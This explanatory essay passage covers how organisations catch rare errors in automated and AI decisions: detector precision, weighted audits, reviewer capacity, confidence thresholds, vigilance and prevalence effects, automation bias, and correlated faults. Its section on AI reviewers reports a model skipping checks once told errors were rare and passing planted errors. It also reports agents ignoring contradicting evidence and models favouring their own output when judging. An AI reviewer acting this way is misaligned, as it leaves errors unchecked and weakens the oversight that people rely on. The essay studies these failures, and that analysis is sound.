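Replaying conversations still requires large samples. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. At 100 million uses a day, a failure that rare would still happen ten times a day.

### Detecting rare failures in live use

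Once a system is in public use, the sample is as large as it can be, but people can't read all of it. Developers use software to flag suspicious cases, but, as with misread letters, most flags are false alarms when real cases are rare. Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged cases that are real:

precision = (catch rate × prevalence) / (catch rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

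Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the software catches 99% of dangerous conversations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million conversations, 100 are dangerous, and the software flags 99 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%.

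A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 but caught only 70% of dangerous ones, reviewers would receive 170 conversations instead of 10,098. About 41% of them would be dangerous, but the other 30 dangerous conversations would never reach a reviewer.

OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to its estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. The company says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

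False alarms also make prevalence hard to estimate. In the first example, the software flags about 1.01% of conversations, roughly 100 times the true prevalence. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right error rates, this calculation returns the true rate of one in 10,000. But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, it returns about 11 in 10,000, roughly 11 times the true rate.

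### Audits that favour suspicious cases

Human auditors can check the software's results, but a random sample would contain few dangerous conversations, if any. It makes sense to sample flagged conversations at a higher rate and then correct for the uneven sampling, as Angell and colleagues do with their altered models. To make the correction, auditors weight each conversation they read by one divided by its chance of selection.

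Suppose the software flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and the auditors read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation they read stands for 10, and each unflagged one stands for 990. If they find 10 dangerous conversations, all of them flagged, the weighted estimate is 100 in a million. Without weights, they would report 10 in 2,000, which is 50 times too high.

The weights work only if every conversation has some chance of selection. Unless auditors also sample the unflagged pile, they won't count the dangerous conversations that the software missed. If they sample 1,000 unflagged conversations and find none that are dangerous, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% of the pile, or 2,970 dangerous conversations. The software's catch rate could then be anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%.

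To show that the software misses no more than 100 dangerous conversations, the auditors would have to read about 29,700 unflagged conversations and find no dangerous ones. At one minute each, that would take nearly 500 hours.

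## Deciding which cases a person reviews

An audit needs only a sample of cases, but prior review has to reach the individual errors, so reviewers must keep up with the cases as they arrive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this requirement as a capacity condition:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases people must review in a given period, L is the reviewer time per case, and C is the reviewer time available.

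When reviewing all V cases would take more time than reviewers have (V × L > C), the organisation must leave some cases unreviewed or spend less time on each. Either way, reviewers find a smaller share of the errors. If p is the failure rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers find, the organisation learns of Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). An overloaded team therefore reports fewer errors per case while missing more of them, which can make the automated system appear to be improving.

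Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Examiners get fewer hours for each application after they are promoted, and research that Naito cites found that they then search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average.

If a system makes 100 million decisions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take about 833,000 hours a day. That would require about 104,000 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off.

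Suppose the organisation instead uses a detector that catches 95% of the 1,000 harmful errors a day and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. Reviewers receive about a million flags a day, and the staff needed falls to about 1,040. But only about one flag in 1,000 is a harmful error, so a reviewer checking 960 flags in a shift will see about one. Reviewers will miss some of the 950 harmful errors in the queue, and the other 50 will take effect without review.

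Nearly all of this work comes from false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the staff to about 105, while raising the catch rate to 99% would add only 40 flags a day.

Growth can cancel out these savings. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fully occupied staff provides enough capacity for 2.6 years. By the same formula, a 99% cut in load would keep it within capacity for about 17.6 years, or two years if the load grows tenfold each year. Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and these growth rates are assumptions. But volume can jump. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

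*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. If cases exceed that limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers.

### Confidence thresholds

A simple way to choose cases is to send people those in which the machine is least confident, as the postal software does. Chow's rule, from work that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, shows where to put the threshold. For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the probability that "yes" is correct, and let c be the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Saying "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − p, and saying "no" has an expected cost of p. A person should take the case when neither is cheaper than a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive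 Classification* (2020) gives the condition as:

c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the machine decides alone when p is above 80% or below 20%. If a review costs 30 cents and an error costs $300, c is 0.001, and a person should review any case with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

The rule works only if p is accurate. An error that the machine makes with 99.99% confidence reaches a reviewer only if the threshold sends nearly every case to review. The number of such errors depends on how the machine's confidence is measured.

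*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests a threshold now in government use in Bangladesh. A model drafts a typed record from each page of a handwritten land register, and a person checks the draft, either quickly or field by field. The confidence in a field is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in it. A page qualifies for the quick check if the confidence in every field is at least 99%.

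The test used 5,122 index pages from 15 villages that the model had not seen in training. Of these pages, 2,702 (52.8%) qualified for the quick check, and 19 of those contained an error. Of all pages with errors, 97.2% went to full review.

In five of the 15 villages, more than 1% of the quick-check pages were wrong. The researchers had also chosen the 99% threshold after looking at some of the test villages. When they used other villages to find the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy, that threshold passed 70.2% of the test pages, but only 98.7% of those were correct. They advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing its quick-check pages.

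The confidence that general-purpose models state can be a much worse guide to which cases need review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models on extracting fields such as invoice totals from three public sets of documents. Using the models' own confidence signals, a business that allowed up to 10% of approved fields to be wrong could automatically approve between 0.1% and 7.0% of all fields.

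A score built from other evidence raised this to between 49% and 72%. It used the legibility of the image, how the value's position compared with similar documents, whether the amounts added up, and whether a second model gave the same answer. Asking one model five times and checking how often its answers matched did not help, because a model that systematically misreads a figure will return the same wrong figure each time. Even with the better score, the error limit was far too loose for paying invoices unchecked.

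### Equal accuracy, unequal review

A better confidence measure can save a lot of human work without making the machine any more accurate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict of yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous, and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They calculated the share of cases that the system and its reviewers would get right together:

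reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Working alone on the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. On the second half, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to show that it met a reliability target of 76%, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong verdict, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with this ability.

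The researchers assumed, without having people review these cases, that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right 81% of the time. Many confident errors remained. The formula implies that about 16% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 kept were wrong, or about 11% of all its cases.

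The gap between the two systems' review rates also depends partly on which thresholds their scores allow. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet meeting the target required a person to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and a threshold cannot divide cases that have the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

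### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule is a special case that assumes the second decision-maker is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. A method called learning to defer drops this assumption and estimates how likely the person is to be right about each case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which is to send a case to the person when:

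chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the machine's best answer is right

If the postal software has 70% confidence in its reading of a smudged address, and keyers get such addresses right 60% of the time, the software should handle the case. If it has 90% confidence in its reading of a handwritten street name, and keyers get 97% of those right, a keyer should handle it.

Developers train such a system on past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's decision. This is difficult when errors are rare, since 100,000 past decisions from the running example would include only about one harmful error. The basic rule also doesn't send people the errors the machine makes with high confidence. If people get 99% of a certain kind of case right, they will never receive one where the machine's estimated chance of being right is above 99%. The rule doesn't account for capacity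 either. If people are better than the machine at half the cases, it sends them that half, however few reviewers there are.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A system that assumes constant accuracy will keep sending cases to tired people. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts to the person's recent record of right and wrong decisions. In tests with simulated experts, it performed better than ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. In real use, it could track a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sent them, and only if someone later established the right answers.

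### Severity and reversibility

An organisation can also choose cases by how much damage an error would do. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for this. Let q be the chance that the machine has read a field correctly, D the loss from an error, k the cost of a review, and r the chance that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the reading has an expected cost of (1 − q)D, and reviewing it has an expected cost of k + rD. Review is therefore cheaper when:

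q < 1 − r − k/D

Suppose it costs $1 for a person to review a field on an invoice, and 1% of reviewed fields are still wrong. If an error would cost $1, review is never worthwhile. If an error would cost $10, a person should review the field when the machine's chance of being right is below 89%. For a $10,000 error, that threshold rises to 98.99%. Using one confidence threshold for every field will therefore send people too many trivial fields or too few important ones.

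The threshold in this example never exceeds 99%, however large the loss, because the formula assumes that 1% of fields are wrong after review even when the machine's reading was almost certainly right. That assumption is reasonable if the reviewer types each value from scratch. A reviewer who only corrects visible mistakes would probably leave fewer errors in fields that were already nearly all correct.

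Lonkar's work is theoretical and reports no measurements. It adds a cap on the share of cases that people can review. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the review load within their limits, the system should not process documents automatically.

Reid and colleagues suggest automating low-risk, reversible actions and having people review any that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or low-confidence. Under such a policy, a software agent could move a file to a recoverable folder on its own but would need approval to delete it permanently.

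Routing cases to reviewers by severity lets small errors accumulate, such as a $2 overcharge on a million accounts. It also depends on judging severity correctly beforehand. Lonkar notes that a date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. An error can also hide its own severity. If a company reviews every invoice above $10,000 and its software reads $12,500 as $1,250, that invoice will skip review.

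### Random samples

A random sample gives a confident error the same chance of review as any other case, but that chance is small. In the running example, about 99 million unflagged decisions a day contain 50 harmful errors, or one in 2 million. Ten reviewers who together read 9,600 of these decisions a day would find a harmful error about once every seven months.

Random review therefore prevents almost no harm directly when errors are this rare, though it catches more when they are common. A random sample of 300 land-register pages that qualified for a quick check would contain about two with errors.

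A random sample measures what the other rules miss and also supplies examples for improving them. If developers train a detector only on cases that reviewers have seen, the training data will leave out the kinds of error that the previous detector never flagged.

### Combining the rules for food aid

A recent simulation shows how these methods can work together in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, so it counts dollars rather than decisions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal records of past errors to compare three ways of choosing cases for prior review.

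In risk-based review, a statistical model uses details such as income and household size to rank households by how likely their payment is to be wrong. The reviewer then has to search each case for an error. In AI-based review, a language model reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. In combined review, staff check the flags first, starting with the highest-risk households, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

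Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI-based review | 19 of 27 |
| Risk-based review | 25 of 27 |
| Combined review | 26 of 27 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median. AI-based review alone did well in California, but in Massachusetts it found all the errors it could detect and still fell short of the target. A language model can find a mistyped wage in the file, but it can't find a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file has no record of it.

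Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI tool rather than testing a real one, assuming that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed 50% of the time. These assumptions account for much of the cost advantage, although combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time. The results for AI alone were more sensitive to the assumptions. AI alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which kinds of error it could detect.

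The assumed precision of 80% would be much harder to achieve in a system that rarely fails. If only one decision in 100,000 were harmful, a detector that caught 80% of the harmful decisions could wrongly flag no more than about two in every million harmless ones to reach that precision.

The simulation could include errors that leave no trace in the file because the federal records come from audits of randomly selected households. States draw a sample each month, and auditors interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances. The risk model was trained on past errors from the same records.

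## How often reviewers catch rare errors

In the running example, a reviewer checks 960 flags in a shift, and only about one is a harmful error. The reviewer may miss it because their attention has fallen during the shift, because they have stopped expecting to find anything, or because they accept the machine's answer. Psychologists have studied each cause in separate experiments.

### Attention over a long watch

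During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported its rare double steps.

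*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, describes an experiment in which detection fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments found the same decline in many other tasks. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

People also detect fewer signals when events arrive faster, even if the share that are signals stays the same. In many of these experiments, people became less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, but their ability to tell signals from non-signals did not get worse.

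### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that it differs from Mackworth's result because his signals were brief, while a picture of a bag stays on the screen until the viewer moves on.

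One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or fall into the habit of pressing the "no target" button.

Later data from a baggage-screening game covered much rarer targets. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted 27% of these, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The original paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A screener could therefore do well on illegal items overall and still miss most of the rarest kinds. The same could happen to a reviewer whose queue contains many kinds of error, since each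 kind is rarer than errors as a whole.

Trained people also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause.

The effects of rarity and falling attention may also be harder to separate than the early experiments suggest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which would mean that rarity causes some misses by making the work dull.

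### Accepting the machine's answer

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning* quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

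| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The rarity of errors can't explain this result, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Ten correct answers were enough to establish trust, and reviewers will have far more reason to trust a system that does harm once in 100,000 decisions. But the experiment used a simulated product, so it doesn't show how often radiologists defer to a real one.

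Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the cases that are too hard for the machine, so people lose the practice that would have prepared them for those cases. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a graduate student with a similar problem, who said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated all the code. Postal keyers, who type hundreds of addresses an hour, are partly protected from this loss of skill, unlike someone who steps in once a month.

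### Crowds that miss more than individuals

Companies often have several people label the same case and take a majority vote. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this corrects for the prevalence effect. They first reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven people missed even more.

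The arithmetic explains why. If each person catches an error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers judge independently and each catches the same share of errors, a majority vote catches more errors than a single reviewer when that share is above one half, and fewer when it is below. For example, a majority of seven reviewers catches 71% of errors if each reviewer catches 60%, but 29% if each catches 40%.

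Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and the app gave feedback on those. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the known images (20% or 50%) and the type of answer people gave (yes/no or a probability).

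When 20% of the cells in both streams were cancerous and reviewers answered yes or no, individuals missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells, and crowds of nine missed about 28%. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images to 50% reduced misses but caused more false alarms. Asking for probabilities also reduced the crowds' misses, because averaging them can preserve individual doubts that are lost in a vote.

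The largest improvement came from correcting the crowd's average probability, p, to a new value, f:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. In one set of labels, cells that the crowd rated between about 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 75% of the time. A 50% cut-off would miss all of those cancerous cells. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, for example, the formula turns a rating of 36% into 75%. After the correction, crowds missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. Correcting each person's answers but not the crowd's made things worse, with individuals missing about 58%.

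The crowds had noticed many of the rare cancerous cells but had been too reluctant to report them. However, fitting the correction formula requires enough known positives, and cancerous cells were about 200 times as common in this experiment as harmful errors are in the running example's queue.

### Physicians and programmers checking AI's work

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, a task many physicians now do at work. Four of the replies contained serious errors: one misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

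In one study, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, and four of the 18 drafts contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one physician corrected all four. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. At four in 18 drafts, the errors weren't especially rare. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

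Dissanayake and colleagues studied where a check fails by having 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The instructions included a warning that the test covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect.

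In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did more than run the required test, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. One task asked for a customer's running balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

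The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Beginners caught 17% of defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The comparison is weak because the second group had only six people. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

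### How many errors escape

If reviewers in the running example catch 70% of the 950 harmful errors in their queue each day, they stop 665 and miss 285. Another 50 never reach them, so 335 harmful errors a day take effect. Together, the detector and the reviewers cut the harm rate from one in 100,000 decisions to about one in 300,000.

The 70% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies catch rates from the recent studies to the same queue. Targets were much more common in those studies than in this queue, so real reviewers could catch a smaller share.

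| Catch rate among flagged errors | Errors stopped per day | Errors that escape per day |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (physicians checking drafted messages) | 317 | 683 |
| 39% (people checking an agent's code) | 375 | 625 |
| 70% (assumed) | 665 | 335 |
| 91% (crowds after correction) | 865 | 135 |

Reviewers also overturn good decisions. About a million of the flagged decisions are harmless, and if reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of them, they will reverse 10,000 good decisions a day, 15 for every harmful error they stop. That may be acceptable if an overturned decision only delays a payment by an hour, but not if it cancels someone's benefits. People evaluating measures that make reviewers quicker to object have to count these wrongful reversals too.

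### Seeded errors

Managers can place known errors among real cases to measure the catch rate and to make errors seem less rare. Airport security has long done this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted it, and they must retrain if their monthly score falls too low.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeding also improves detection of real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback raised the share of real targets students found. Spreading these trials through the session worked as well as putting them in one block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

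In later experiments, people searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit of seeding depended on how often the seeded targets matched the real one. Eye tracking suggested that seeding drew people's gaze towards items that looked like the seeded targets, without making them inspect more items. Seeding a queue with misspelt medicine names may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a missed blood clot.

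Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

In the running example, managers would need about 9,200 seeded errors a day and about ten more reviewers to raise the prevalence of errors in the queue from 0.1% to 1%. Raising it to 10% would take about 110,000 seeded errors a day and 115 more reviewers. Staff would also have to make sure that no seeded decision took effect.

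If seeded errors make reviewers more alert, the catch rate measured with them won't apply to a queue without seeding. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping the cases used for feedback separate from those used for measurement, which should contain errors at a realistic rate. Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones, in which case managers will overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

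### Judging first, second reviewers and workload limits

To reduce automation bias, an organisation can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive a machine's help. Dratsch's results suggest that recording a judgement first could prevent many errors, but they compare right suggestions with wrong ones and don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. The method also takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task, so it suits an address that takes four seconds to type better than a medical record that takes an hour to read.

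Adding a second reviewer helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss 9%. But suppose half the errors are easy and each person misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they miss 13%, the average of 1% and 25%. Two reviewers would then leave about 124 of the 950 flagged errors uncaught instead of 86, at twice the staffing cost of one. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Medicine has much more experience with double reading of scans.

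The evidence for workload limits comes mainly from the vigilance experiments, which suggest short spells of work and a modest pace. In typical experiments, people see between 5 and 30 events a minute, a range that includes the postal keyers' average of about 15. But slowing people down isn't enough. Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing searchers to wait before answering did not remove the prevalence effect, and other researchers found that showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help. In the coding study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time on the repair, so this doesn't show that a longer check would have found more defects.

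### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read far more cases than people can, but it may still leave them unchecked. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short business briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up any figure, and under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours.

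In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo gave the model the true rate, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and passed none with an error. When he said the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the 40 and passed nine briefs with a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

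The model was following the trade-off in its instructions. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. If one brief in 1,000 contained an error, checking nothing would be the better choice under the same instructions. Developers can avoid this by requiring the model to check every figure. Whenever the model looked up a line that revealed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief.

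Even thorough checking fails if the model can't recognise the error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on notes that other AI systems might draft from recordings of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of identical notes, then removed, added or altered a fact in one note of each pair. They measured how often a reviewer scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

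Eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts. Neither rewording the instructions nor taking a vote among several answers produced usable detection. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one did help. The better of two versions caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. The other caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to machines.

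AI agents can also ignore evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

A further risk is that an AI reviewer will make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, shows how to calculate the effect. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. Across all cases, the share in which an error escapes both is:

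average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for the reviewer. This happens with people too. In one experiment, 27 programs that people wrote independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Two models trained on similar data should be even more likely to fail together. Ghanem cites research showing that models favour their own output when they judge it, and that models' errors are becoming more alike as they become more capable.

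Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of one indicates independence. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of seeded errors but 20% of the system's own. A developer who tested it only on seeded errors would expect it to miss 95 of the 950 flagged errors a day, but it would miss 190.

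Another company's model may make the same errors, since both companies may have trained on much of the same public text. A human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first also loses some independence. Ordinary software that checks an answer by a different method is more likely to be independent, but only for the errors it covers. A program that adds up the lines of an invoice will catch a total that doesn't match, but not an item missing from both the list and the total.

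## When one fault repeats across many cases

In the running example so far, harmful errors happen independently of one another, so the daily count stays close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). Suppose instead that the system makes no errors on most days, but on one day in 1,000 a fault spoils 1% of its decisions, causing a million errors. The average is still 1,000 a day, but the standard deviation is about 31,600. A defect like this, which produces the same failure in many cases at once, is called a shared fault.

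About 69% of years would contain no such day, and an auditor who checked every decision in one of those years would find no errors. Applying the rule of three to the 36.5 billion clean decisions would be misleading, because they are not independent tests of whether the fault will occur. In effect, the auditor has observed 365 clean days, which is consistent with a fault on as many as one day in 120.

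Once a shared fault occurs, however, it is easy to detect. An auditor who reads 300 random decisions a day has a 95% chance of finding at least one error on the day of the fault. If errors were independent, the same auditor would find one about every 11 months.

Reviewers may or may not notice the fault, depending on how many of the errors the detector flags. If it catches 95% of the million errors, the queue nearly doubles and almost half of it is real errors. If the detector relies on the same faulty data as the system, it may flag none of them, and the queue will look normal.

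Even when the cases reach reviewers, each person sees only a few, and a wrong decision can look right to someone who checks only whether the software followed its rule. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette cites an automated disability rating system for US veterans that awarded much more than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings.

### People whom every system fails

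A shared fault can also follow a person from one organisation to another. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term systemic failure for cases where every decision-maker fails the same individual. It measures how far this exceeds chance by dividing the observed rate by the rate expected if failures were independent:

share of people failed by all k systems / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is one system's failure rate. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three will refuse 0.1% of those applicants. If all three actually refuse 2%, the ratio of actual to expected refusals is 20.

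Toups and Bommasani (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in commercial software. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), they used 11 datasets and nine models, three each for text, images and speech. In every setting, the models all failed or all succeeded more often than by chance. When one model improved, it mainly helped people whom the other models already classified correctly.

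The researchers also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The models' results matched more often than expected by chance on darker skin, and slightly less often on light skin. The dermatologists' results showed no such difference.

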